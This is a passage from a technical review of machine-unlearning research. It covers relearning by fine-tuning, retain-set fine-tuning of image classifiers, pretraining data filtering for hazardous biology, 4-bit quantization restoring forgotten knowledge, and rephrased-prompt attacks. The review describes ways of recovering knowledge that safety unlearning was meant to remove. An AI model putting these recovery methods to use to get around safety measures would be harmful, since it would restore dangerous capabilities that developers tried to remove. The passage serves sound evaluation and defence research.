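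Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, studied object hallucinations in models that take images as well as text. These are errors where a caption mentions things that are not in the picture. They used an existing unlearning method, EFUF, to reduce these errors in LLaVA-v1.5-7B and mPLUG-Owl-7B, then fine-tuned the models on 60, 100 or 140 of the original faulty examples. LLaVA's hallucination rate, measured automatically, was 49.4% originally, 41.8% after unlearning and 48.9% after fine-tuning on 140 examples, which reversed 93% of the reduction. The rates for mPLUG-Owl were 69.6%, 43.6% and 59.1%, a reversal of 60%. The share reversed grew with each increase in the number of examples.

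LLaVA's recovery is smaller on human-verified scores than on the automatic check. Unlearning lowered the human-verified rate from 42% to 24%, and after 140 examples it rose only to 29%, recovering 28% of the drop. The automatic check's figure of 93% is less reliable because unlearning had lowered that score by less than eight points. For mPLUG-Owl the two measures are closer, at 60% and 50%.

*Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested a newer model, Gemma4-E4B, with three attacks meant to recover forgotten knowledge. Training the model to say "I don't know" gave attackers the lowest average success rate, 8.8%. It also reduced the model's average score on two general image-and-text benchmarks to 35.1, so the paper ranks methods by a score that combines resistance to the attacks with general ability.

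## Telling hidden knowledge from knowledge taught again

A score can rise after fine-tuning because the training brought out knowledge that survived unlearning, taught the model the same facts again, or made it better at taking the test. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, where random guessing scores 25%. A model that switched from guessing to this habit after seeing sample questions would gain 21 percentage points without learning any biology. In another experiment, models often scored higher on hazardous biology after training on documents that deliberately misstated it. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting shortcuts of this kind.

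A rise in score is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge unless the experiment has a control. One control is a held-out-facts test, in which the model is trained on some of the forgotten facts and asked about others that can't be inferred from them. Another is to fine-tune a reference model that never had the knowledge in the same way, as Hu and colleagues did for the titles of TOFU's invented books. If the unlearned model improves much more than the reference model, the difference must come from something the unlearned model kept.

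### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has to forget whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. Now imagine a world where the right answer is 1949, and a second model that learned from that world's text and then went through the same unlearning. If unlearning removes the fact, the weights of the two models differ only through the randomness of training, and nobody could tell from the weights which world a model came from. In symbols, unlearning removes the answer if and only if

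$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, treated as a random variable, $\theta$ stands for the weights after the original training, and $U$ is the unlearning process. $I$ is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A question with two equally likely answers carries one bit of uncertainty. If someone who held the weights could answer it correctly 90% of the time, the weights would contain at least 0.53 bits about it.

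The definition only works for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. Nobody can compute it for a real language model either, because that would require training many models on alternative histories. Deeb and Roger therefore look for evidence that information remains. The mutual information must be high if an attack can recover the answers from the weights, and is probably low if every attack fails.

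Their test begins with a list of independent facts that the model knows. They split the list at random into a set $T$ and a set $V$, and unlearn both. The attacker gets the weights and the facts in $T$, and tries to recover the facts in $V$. The best unlearning method is then the one that leaves the lowest accuracy on $V$ under the strongest attack, averaged over different ways of splitting the list:

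$$U^* = \arg\min_{U}\;\max_{\text{Attack}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\Big[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big]$$

The attack is plain fine-tuning on $T$. If unlearning only taught the model to withhold certain facts, training on $T$ should undo this and bring back the facts in $V$ too. But if unlearning erased the facts, $T$ contains nothing from which the model could learn those in $V$. The attacker can therefore train on hundreds of facts without teaching the model the test answers, whereas earlier relearning experiments had to use very little text to avoid that risk.

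Deeb and Roger built four datasets:

| Dataset | Facts | Where the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Years of major events in the 20th century | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into subject categories that share little information | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, without near-duplicates | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random years of birth | Fine-tuning |

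Each dataset has splits of 157 facts. Four splits form $T$, the 628 training facts, and one forms $V$. Many WMDP questions rely on the same piece of information or test the same skill, so Deeb and Roger kept only 785 of the 3,260 questions to achieve independence.

They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on randomly chosen wrong answers. They wrote the facts as ordinary sentences for unlearning and as multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained knowledge fell by no more than 5% of its original value. To make the attack strong, they tried six learning rates for six passes through $T$ and kept the best result.

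### The recovery rate

Deeb and Roger report their results as a *recovery rate*:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

The recovery rate differs from the recovered share in two ways. First, the original model goes through the same retraining, so any benefit from practice at multiple-choice questions appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The recovered share doesn't adjust for that benefit. Second, the recovery rate doesn't subtract the score after unlearning, so lucky guesses count as recovery.

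If the original model reaches 70% after retraining and the unlearned model reaches 62%, the recovery rate is 62/70, or 89%. Correcting both scores for guessing on four-option questions lowers the rate to 82%. Without that correction, a model that had lost everything would still score about 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 36%. Accuracy before retraining also matters, because a method that never made the model forget would have a recovery rate near 100%. Training on wrong answers lowered that accuracy less than the other two methods did.

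Every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% on all three datasets of knowledge from pretraining, so most of the information was still in the weights. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the Years dataset until accuracy on retained knowledge had dropped to 25%, retraining brought back most of the forgotten dates. The need to protect utility therefore can't be the main reason these methods leave so much information in the weights.

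Retraining on hundreds of multiple-choice questions might teach a model to pick the longest answer, which could inflate the result on WMDP-Deduped. That shortcut can't explain why accuracy also returned nearly to its original level on Years, because every option there is a four-digit number.

The test relies on the model hiding facts through a general habit. If unlearning hid each fact in a separate part of the network, training on $T$ might leave $V$ hidden. Deeb and Roger built a difficult case to see how much this matters. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. They then froze those layers and trained the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays and keep the others. The facts had to remain in the frozen layers, and the model had to learn person by person which ones to hide. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten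 birthdays and was 82% on those it was meant to keep. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83%. The test can therefore detect quite selective hiding, although it might still miss facts hidden in other ways.

### The random-birthdays correction

Independence is most certain in the Random Birthdays dataset, because a random generator produced every name and year. Deeb and Roger checked this by retraining a model that had never learned any of the birthdays. Its best accuracy on $V$ was 31.2%. Guessing gives 25% on average, but choosing the best of many measurements can by itself raise that a little.

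An early version of the paper reported that retraining recovered these facts too. After a reviewer for the ICLR conference asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. They replaced the duplicates and reran the experiment. The recovery rate fell below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but stayed high for RMU.

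If the original model answers almost every question correctly, as one would expect after fine-tuning on the answers, a rate below 35% means an accuracy below about 35%. That is close to the 31.2% from the model that had never learned the birthdays, so a rate of 35% doesn't mean that a third of the knowledge came back. Judging by this attack, two of the three methods seem to have removed most of the information.

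Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes to a model, which further training can easily reverse. Random birthdays are also unconnected to anything else the model knows, whereas the date of a coronation may appear in many documents alongside related events. The experiment used only one dataset of invented facts, so it can't show which difference matters.

This is a problem for TOFU and other benchmarks built on invented facts. A method could succeed by undoing a short fine-tuning run, yet fail on knowledge the model acquired throughout pretraining. Even invented facts aren't always easy to erase; Yoon and colleagues recovered most of the forgotten names in TOFU. An attack that recovers invented facts is good evidence against the unlearning method, but a failed attack gives little evidence of how the method would handle real biology.

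A reference model for TOFU needs only a short fine-tuning run, but one for knowledge learned in pretraining needs another pretraining run. Researchers have dealt with this by studying small image classifiers, which take little compute to train from scratch, and more recently by pretraining language models on filtered text.

### Image classifiers that never saw the forgotten pictures

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied networks that sort photographs into classes. Most of their experiments used a ResNet-18 network and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Their main forget set was 500 airplane pictures, a tenth of that class.

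They chose atypical pictures of airplanes. A classifier will usually label an ordinary airplane photograph correctly even if it never trained on that photograph, so its accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't reveal whether it trained on them. But a classifier retrained from scratch without the atypical pictures got fewer than half of them right.

Several unlearning methods, including SCRUB and circuit breakers, lowered accuracy on the forgotten pictures to around 50%. Circuit breakers push a network's internal activations on forget-set examples away from their original directions. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned classifiers on the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten pictures, and accuracy on those pictures rose to nearly 100%. The classifier retrained from scratch stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the increase must have come from traces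 of the forgotten pictures in the unlearned weights.

The comparison also shows when fine-tuning teaches the classifier something. When Siddiqui and colleagues added up to 100 of the forgotten airplanes to the fine-tuning data, the retrained classifier became slightly better at recognizing the others. When they used atypical pictures from all ten classes, this gain disappeared, but many of the unlearned classifiers still recovered to nearly 100%. In both cases, teaching accounts for only a small part of the recovery.

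The effect was weaker when the researchers fine-tuned on test pictures that the original classifier had never trained on, instead of the retain set. An attacker without the original training data might therefore recover less.

### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for an explanation in how far unlearning had moved the weights. They measured the ordinary Euclidean distance between the original weights $\theta_P$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_U$, and they also tested networks at points along the straight line between the two:

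$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_P + \lambda\,\theta_U, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Two networks are separated by a barrier if accuracy collapses somewhere on the line between their weights. There was a barrier between the original classifier and the one retrained from scratch, but not between the original and the one unlearned with SCRUB. SCRUB, circuit breakers and relabelling the forgotten pictures at random all moved the weights only a short way, and were among the methods most vulnerable to relearning. Their networks stayed close enough to the original for ordinary training to undo the change.

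The remedy was to move the weights further from their original values. One method, Weight Distortion, adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the network by training it on the retain set. Another, Weight Dist Reg, directly rewards distance from the original weights while the network trains on the retain set. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. A third method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, is meant to create a barrier by making the network perform badly halfway along the line between the original and new weights. It created the barrier, but the weights stayed fairly close to the original and the network resisted relearning less well. Distance from the original weights therefore predicted resistance better than the presence of a barrier did.

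The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on test pictures, so some of the protection makes the classifier less useful. A large distance does not prove that knowledge is gone, because reordering the neurons in a layer, together with their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing what the network computes. Distance also does not predict every kind of recovery. Storing these classifiers at lower precision did not bring the forgotten pictures back, even for methods that had barely moved the weights.

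### Language models pretrained on filtered text

O'Brien and colleagues made the equivalent comparison for language models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text without most of the documents on hazardous biology.

The filter searches every document for terms from a blocklist. The strict version drops any document with two or more, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main training phase and 9.36% from a shorter final phase. In a weaker version, a classifier reviews the documents flagged in the final phase and puts the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

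To limit guesswork, O'Brien and colleagues dropped the WMDP questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a version in which the model rates each possible answer separately, without seeing the others. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this version.

They then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. According to the paper, the filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models given circuit breakers after their original training. Because the fine-tuning text contained the unwanted knowledge, this experiment measures how quickly a model can learn a subject. Some of what the protected models appeared to regain may have been new to them.

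Fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of general encyclopedia articles, gave clearer evidence of hidden knowledge. It quickly made circuit breakers ineffective but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. General articles are unlikely to have taught the models the answers, so the knowledge that returned must have been in the weights already. Siddiqui and colleagues found the same contrast with airplane pictures.

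In a later study, removing whole documents gave only a small lead over unlearning, but removing individual tokens gave a large one. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Some models trained without medical documents. Others trained on documents in which a special marker replaced only the medical tokens. With token filtering, the finished model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth.

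Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU, while the model trained without medical tokens needed 13 times as many. The RMU model started out much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, but it improved steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, as one would expect if the knowledge was already there.

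Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, ran a similar comparison that included a new method. Their method filters out medical documents, then takes one step of gradient ascent on some of them after every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining. The table gives the number of PubMed tokens, in millions, that each model needed to match the unfiltered model's predictions.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
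|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining | 0.39 | 2.09 |

All these amounts are small. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, and even 2.09 million is 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. They are hard to compare with the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment because the two studies measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, whereas answering a WMDP question usually requires a particular fact. The small amounts in the table therefore don't show that a model can learn medicine from one book.

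RMU again looked more thorough before fine-tuning than after. In a model with 1.03 billion parameters, it lowered performance on medical questions more than gradient ascent during pretraining did. Yet the RMU model needed about a fourteenth as many fine-tuning tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model.

Glarou and Jaggi's own model needed 20 times as much text as a model that had never read the filtered documents, but this resistance is harder to interpret. The model may have kept less of the medical knowledge that slipped through the filter, but gradient ascent may also have made medical text harder for it to learn. Glarou and Jaggi leave this question to future work. Deeb and Roger had already raised the same objection to measuring removal by relearning time, since some methods are designed to slow fine-tuning whether or not the knowledge is gone.

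### What filtering cannot prevent

A filtered model is only an approximate reference model, because filters miss some unwanted documents and remove some harmless ones. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). This reduced the model's advantage over random guessing by 33% on a test of harmful capabilities, so much of that advantage remained.

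*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes a method that tolerates such mistakes better. During pretraining, only a designated part of the network learns from text labelled as unwanted, and the developer can later remove that part. Unwanted text that had not been labelled as such also tended to update that part. In tests with labelling errors, the method removed more of the unwanted knowledge than filtering did. However, in describing GRAM, an experimental access-control method, Anthropic warns that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

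Outsiders also know little about how companies filter their data. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies have the resources for this kind of work but reveal very little about pretraining. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of an open-weight model. Without a matching unfiltered model, outside researchers can't measure the filter's effect.

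Filtering cannot stop someone from teaching the model the missing knowledge later. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of fine-tuning and that an attacker able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think the main obstacle may be getting good training text, since producing the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000. Suitable text is much easier to get for subjects such as medicine, where millions of tokens are already public.

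The evidence from O'Brien and colleagues also suggests that filtering works better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies. Models trained on text without toxic material did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than models trained on unfiltered text. They suggest that a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without knowing any particular fact, so removing a small set of documents would not prevent this behavior.

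A filtered model can also use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, each easy to answer with the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breakers made them fail even with the abstract, because that method interferes with how a model processes text on the subject. But all the defences failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models before supplying the abstracts.

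## Quantization experiments

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision. It avoids the main difficulty with fine-tuning attacks because it can't teach the model anything. It requires no text about the forgotten subject, so any knowledge that comes back must have been in the weights already. People also quantize models to run them on cheaper hardware. Language models usually store each weight in 16 bits, which researchers in this area call full precision, and quantization cuts that to 8 or 4 bits.

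Anyone who downloads a model can quantize it, often by changing one setting. People who can only send inputs can't choose the precision, but a company might apply unlearning to a model and test it at 16 bits, then serve them an untested 4-bit version. They could then get the unlearned knowledge without attacking the model.

### How rounding undoes small changes

The simplest scheme, round-to-nearest, replaces each weight with the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. For a block of weights $w$ stored at $N$ bits each, the rounded weights are

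$$Q(w) = \Delta\cdot\text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between grid points. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues use the example of a block whose largest weight is 200. Real weights are much smaller, but only the proportions matter. At 4 bits, $\Delta$ is 200 ÷ 8 = 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0 and every weight between 12.5 and 37.5 becomes 25. At 8 bits, $\Delta$ is 200 ÷ 128 = 1.5625.

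Suppose unlearning lowers a weight by 1. At 4 bits, a drop from 20 to 19 disappears because both values round to 25, but a drop from 13 to 12 changes the rounded value from 25 to 0. For a weight placed at random within its interval of width $\Delta$, a change of size $d$ smaller than $\Delta$ alters the rounded value with probability $d/\Delta$. For a change of 1, this probability is 1 ÷ 25 = 0.04 at 4 bits and 1 ÷ 1.5625 = 0.64 at 8 bits.

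Zhang and colleagues state the condition more strictly, writing that a change must exceed $\Delta$ to show after quantization, though their worked example requires half of $\Delta$. A change of at least $\Delta$ always shows, and a weight at the exact centre of its interval needs a change of half of $\Delta$. Smaller changes sometimes survive rounding, which makes them larger. The weight that fell by 1, from 13 to 12, falls by 25 after rounding. Across many weights the average change stays the same, since 0.04 × 25 = 1. Rounding to 4 bits therefore replaces many small changes with a few large ones. Most weights become identical in the original and unlearned models, but only an experiment can show whether the remaining differences are enough to keep the knowledge hidden.

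Unlearning updates are small by design. Zhang and colleagues note that experiments on MUSE use a peak learning rate of 0.00001, while the original training of Llama-3-8B used 0.0003, 30 times as high. The retain loss also discourages large changes.

Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, measured how little unlearning changes a model's weights. They used gradient difference to unlearn the MUSE news articles from Llama-2-7B, which left 83% of the weights unchanged. The average change was 0.00003, about one nine-thousandth of the 4-bit step when a single grid covers the whole model. With a separate grid for each weight matrix, 99.94% of the weights rounded to the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning.

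At 8 bits, the share of matching weights was almost as high, at 99.00%, yet 8-bit quantization usually leaves unlearning intact. Two models can therefore have mostly matching weights and still behave differently. The real overlap is also probably lower than this calculation suggests, because practical quantization methods tend to use a separate grid for each small block of weights, which gives most blocks a finer grid than the one assumed here.

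### What came back on MUSE

Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on the news and Harry Potter parts of MUSE. The methods were gradient ascent and NPO, each used alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, or with a KL penalty, which measures how far the model's predictions on retain-set text have drifted from the original model's. They used Llama-2-7B for the news articles and, for the novels, ICLM-7B, whose pretraining data did not include the Harry Potter books.

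The researchers tested verbatim memory by giving a model the opening of a forgotten passage and comparing its continuation with the real text. They tested knowledge by comparing the model's answers to questions about the material with the correct ones. Both scores measure overlap in wording on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured utility by the knowledge score on the retain set.

Zhang and colleagues report that models unlearned using methods with a utility constraint retained an average of 21% of the forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Quantizing to 8 bits made little difference, and no verbatim or knowledge score for those methods rose by more than two points.

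The experiments on the news articles also included two more advanced 4-bit schemes, GPTQ and AWQ. GPTQ adjusts the weights to reduce rounding error, and AWQ protects the weights with the most influence. Both use sample text, usually general material such as Wikipedia. For gradient ascent with the KL penalty, the verbatim score was 33.8 with round-to-nearest, 33.7 with AWQ and 33.2 with GPTQ.

The full results for that method on the news articles show what quantization did:

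| Model | Verbatim, 16-bit | Verbatim, 4-bit | Knowledge, 16-bit | Knowledge, 4-bit | Utility, 16-bit | Utility, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 34.2 | 63.9 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| Unlearned | 14.1 | 33.8 | 27.1 | 50.9 | 23.1 | 45.8 |
| Reference | 20.8 | 18.5 | 33.1 | 36.0 | 55.0 | 46.5 |

After quantization, the unlearned model's verbatim score was 33.8, almost the same as the quantized original model's 34.2. The quantized reference model, which had never trained on the forgotten articles, scored 18.5, since any model can match some of the wording by chance or from related text. The unlearned model's extra 15 points therefore come from traces of those articles.

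Utility also nearly doubled, from 23.1 to 45.8. Unlearning had damaged the model's answers about articles it was meant to keep, and quantization reversed most of that damage. A general improvement at answering questions may therefore explain part of the rise in the forget-set knowledge score. It can't explain all of it, because the quantized reference model scored 15 points lower on the forgotten articles despite having slightly better utility.

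The headline figure of 83% needs some care because quantization also damages the original model, whose verbatim score on the news articles fell from 58.4 to 34.2. Zhang and colleagues' calculation for one model trained on the novels shows that they divide the score after quantization by the quantized original's score. Calculated this way, the four constrained methods retained an average of 92% of the original's verbatim memory of the news articles at 4 bits. Dividing by the full-precision original's score gives 54%. For the model in the table, the recovered share is 98% relative to the quantized original and 44% relative to the full-precision one. The higher figures measure how much of the unlearning was undone, while the lower ones measure how much of the original model's recall a user would get back.

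The effect was smaller on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, whom language models know from pretraining. Quantizing a model unlearned with gradient ascent to 4 bits raised its question-answering score from 27.6 to 49.3. The original model scored 76.4, so quantization recovered 44% of the lost score. It recovered 43% for a model trained to say it didn't know, and 16% for a model unlearned with NPO. These percentages are relative to the full-precision original, so they are probably lower than they would be relative to a quantized original.

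### When the unlearned model is ruined

Gradient ascent without a utility constraint had verbatim and knowledge scores of zero on MUSE at every precision, but its utility was also zero. It seemed to withstand quantization only because unlearning had ruined the model and rounding the weights did not repair it.

A model with zero utility can still recover, however. NPO without a constraint also scored zero on everything at full precision, but at 4 bits its utility on the news articles rose to 27.9 and its verbatim score to 16.2. RMU's utility on the Harry Potter benchmark rose from zero to 41.8 after quantization, and its verbatim score rose from 14.2 to 50.5. Before quantization, these models performed as badly as the one unlearned by gradient ascent, but their weights must still have contained much of what they seemed to have lost. They probably recovered because their weights had moved less.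 Gradient ascent keeps changing the weights after an example is forgotten, whereas NPO's updates shrink.

### Making the changes large enough to survive

If small changes are the problem, a developer can make larger ones. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, to 0.0001, and limited the damage by updating only some parts of the network. For each module $i$, such as an attention head or a feed-forward block, they calculated the size of the forget loss's gradient:

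$$s_i = \big\lVert \nabla_{\theta_i} L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) \big\rVert$$

They then updated only the highest-scoring modules, between the top 1% and the top 10%, and froze the rest. They call the method SURE.

On the novels, SURE lowered the 4-bit verbatim score for NPO with the KL penalty from 70.9 to 16.1, close to the quantized reference model's 13.6. Utility fell from 50.4 to 34.9. The model had stopped reciting the novels but could still answer questions about them, with a knowledge score of 36.9, almost the same as the quantized original's 36.8.

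Gradient ascent with retain-set training gave better results. The 4-bit verbatim score fell to zero and the knowledge score to 4.8, while utility fell from 51.9 to 46.2. But the model's score on a trivia test outside the retain set dropped from 6.0 to zero. Zhang and colleagues attribute this kind of damage to the high learning rate, which biases the model towards the retain set. When they used that learning rate on the whole network, utility at full precision fell almost to zero for three of the four methods.

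QUAIL is designed to force larger weight changes by adding a loss on the model's outputs. The loss compares the *logits* of the original and unlearned models, which are the raw scores they give each possible next token. For each token $k$, let $d_k$ be the distance between the two models' logits and $m$ the minimum distance required. The penalty is $\max(0,\,m-d_k)$, and the added loss is its average over all tokens. Mishra and Mehreen set $m$ to 0.5, so the loss penalizes every logit that has moved by less than 0.5 on forget-set text. They argue that a large enough change in the logits will force the weights across rounding boundaries. But many tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in a logit, and ordinary unlearning already changes a model's answers dramatically through weight changes that mostly disappear at 4 bits.

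Mishra and Mehreen's own results on the news articles give little support to their method. Gradient difference without the added loss had a 4-bit verbatim score of 24.4. Adding the loss gave scores from 24.2 to 37.0 across ten settings, only one of which improved on that baseline, by 0.2 points. The original model scored 36.2 after quantization. With the setting they favour, the model had hardly forgotten the articles even at full precision, where its knowledge score was 54.7. They also report success on a set of tweets containing misinformation, but the original model scored 16.2 on that test and the unlearned models scored between 16.4 and 17.7, so there was no forgetting for quantization to reverse.

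Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, treat rounding as a disturbance to the weights. If $E$ is the rounding error added to weights $W$, the loss on the unlearning objective changes approximately as

$$L(W+E) \approx L(W) + g^{\top}E + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\top}HE$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. On their account, unlearning leaves the model in a narrow region of weights where it appears to have forgotten, and rounding knocks it out of that region.

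Their evidence includes a plot showing that the forget loss changes more sharply than the retain loss when the weights move in two random directions. This sensitivity may explain why forgetting is fragile, but it doesn't easily explain why utility improved in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, since random disturbances usually make a model worse. A return towards the original weights accounts for both the recovered knowledge and the better utility.

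The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose has two parts. During unlearning, they round the rows of weights that affect the forget loss most relative to the retain loss, so that training prepares these rows for quantization. They also update only the layers that matter much more for forgetting than for retaining. The 4-bit scores below are for the news articles and gradient ascent with the KL penalty:

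| Model at 4 bits | Verbatim | Knowledge | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned, no remedy | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| SURE | 19.3 | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 22.2 | 33.0 | 38.9 |
| Reference model | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |

Both remedies bring the forget scores close to the reference model's but leave utility well below the reference model's. The newer method loses less utility than SURE. It was less effective with other quantization schemes, with verbatim scores of 26.0 under AWQ and 23.5 under GPTQ. The scores for the model without a remedy are identical to Zhang and colleagues', so this study does not independently replicate the original effect.

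### When quantization recovers little

Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, ran the same six methods on MUSE and got very different results. After quantization to 4 bits, no verbatim or knowledge score on the forget set rose by more than 1.4 points, and most fell. Their measurements show almost no recovery, although they describe standard unlearning as failing under quantization.

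On the news articles, some methods had removed too little knowledge for recovery to be possible. Gradient ascent with the KL penalty, for example, lowered the verbatim score only from 56.9 to 49.0. Too little forgetting can't explain the result on the novels, where the same method lowered the score from 99.7 to zero and kept most of the model's utility. The score stayed at zero after 4-bit quantization, although the original model still scored 94.8 when quantized. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the corresponding score rose from 13.0 to 75.6.

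The studies used different base models for the novels, since Abitante and colleagues used Llama-2-7B throughout. They also chose the weight of the retain loss separately. Larger changes to the model's weights would explain why the forgetting survived quantization, but we can't tell from the published scores whether this happened. Quantization doesn't undo every run of a given unlearning method.

Abitante and colleagues also tried unlearning with LoRA. They trained the thin matrices at a learning rate of at least 0.0001 and merged them into the model before quantizing it. After gradient ascent with the KL penalty on the novels, the 4-bit model had a verbatim score of 0.14, a knowledge score of zero and a utility of 50.3, close to the quantized original's 51.1. The LoRA model forgot almost nothing from the news articles. The study shows that a 4-bit model can lose most of its memory of the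 novels and remain useful on the retain set, but it doesn't establish that LoRA prevents recovery, because the models unlearned without LoRA hadn't recovered either.

Merging the LoRA matrices into the main weights may matter a great deal. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) unlearned TOFU authors from a Llama-3 model whose main weights were already stored at 4 bits. It kept the unlearning in separate 16-bit LoRA matrices and simulated rounding these to 4 bits. The rounding raised accuracy on the forgotten authors from 0.028 to 0.262 for unlearning by gradient ascent, and from 0.008 to 0.151 for gradient difference. Models that had failed to forget the authors scored around 0.6, so less than half of the knowledge came back.

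When Khan and Sohel merged the matrices into the model and applied real 4-bit quantization, they found no such recovery. Their simulation therefore applies to one particular way of storing an unlearned model, and the process differs from the one Zhang and colleagues studied. The main weights didn't change, so rounding couldn't return them to their original values. Instead, it probably weakened the unlearning by setting many small numbers in the LoRA matrices to zero.

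Khan and Sohel also conclude that 8-bit rounding is harmless, but their evidence is weak. Every model in their main comparison scored exactly zero at 8 bits, including ones that had never forgotten the authors and scored around 0.6 at both 16 and 4 bits. Finer rounding shouldn't erase knowledge that coarser rounding preserves, so the 8-bit test may have been faulty. In a separate test with real 8-bit quantization, two of the merged models regained some knowledge.

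Results also varied between runs. SalUn updates only the weights most relevant to the forget set. After 4-bit quantization, its accuracy on the forgotten authors was 0.051 in the first run but averaged 0.100 (standard deviation 0.049) across three runs with different random seeds. A single run could therefore make the method look much safer or much weaker than it usually is.

Khan and Sohel tried to make unlearning survive rounding by including a simulated 4-bit version of the model in training. Accuracy on the forgotten authors stayed low at 4 bits, at about 0.04 in all three runs. But the model was unusable, because its accuracy on the authors it was meant to keep was also below 0.05, compared with 0.52 after gradient ascent. With a weaker setting, accuracy on the retained authors was 0.317, but the model still scored 0.275 on the forgotten authors at full precision.

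*KUDA* (2026) reports more encouraging results for its own unlearning method, which changes a model's internal representations. Neither 4-bit nor 8-bit quantization consistently restored the unlearned knowledge on the paper's benchmarks, which include WMDP, although 4-bit quantization somewhat reduced the model's utility. The paper did not run these quantization tests on other methods.

None of the quantization studies described here tested an image generator. Rounding could also undo small changes to an image generator's weights, but small changes didn't always lead to recovery in Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers.

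## Prompting experiments on language models

Prompt attacks change only the input, not the weights. Most need only the lowest access level, so they matter even for a model that people can reach only through a company's service. Unlike quantization, a prompt can give the model information, so a correct answer is evidence that knowledge survived unlearning only if the prompt didn't supply the answer and the model didn't guess it.

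### Rephrased questions, other languages and worked examples

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used *model editing*, which changes weights directly, to delete particular facts from GPT-J, an early open model. They counted an attack as successful if the deleted fact was among a fixed number of candidate answers, since an attacker can try every entry on a short list. Their attacks recovered the deleted facts 38% of the time. Some attacks only reworded the question, which could work because an edit made for one wording did not always cover others. Others searched the model's activations for traces of the fact, which requires access to the weights.

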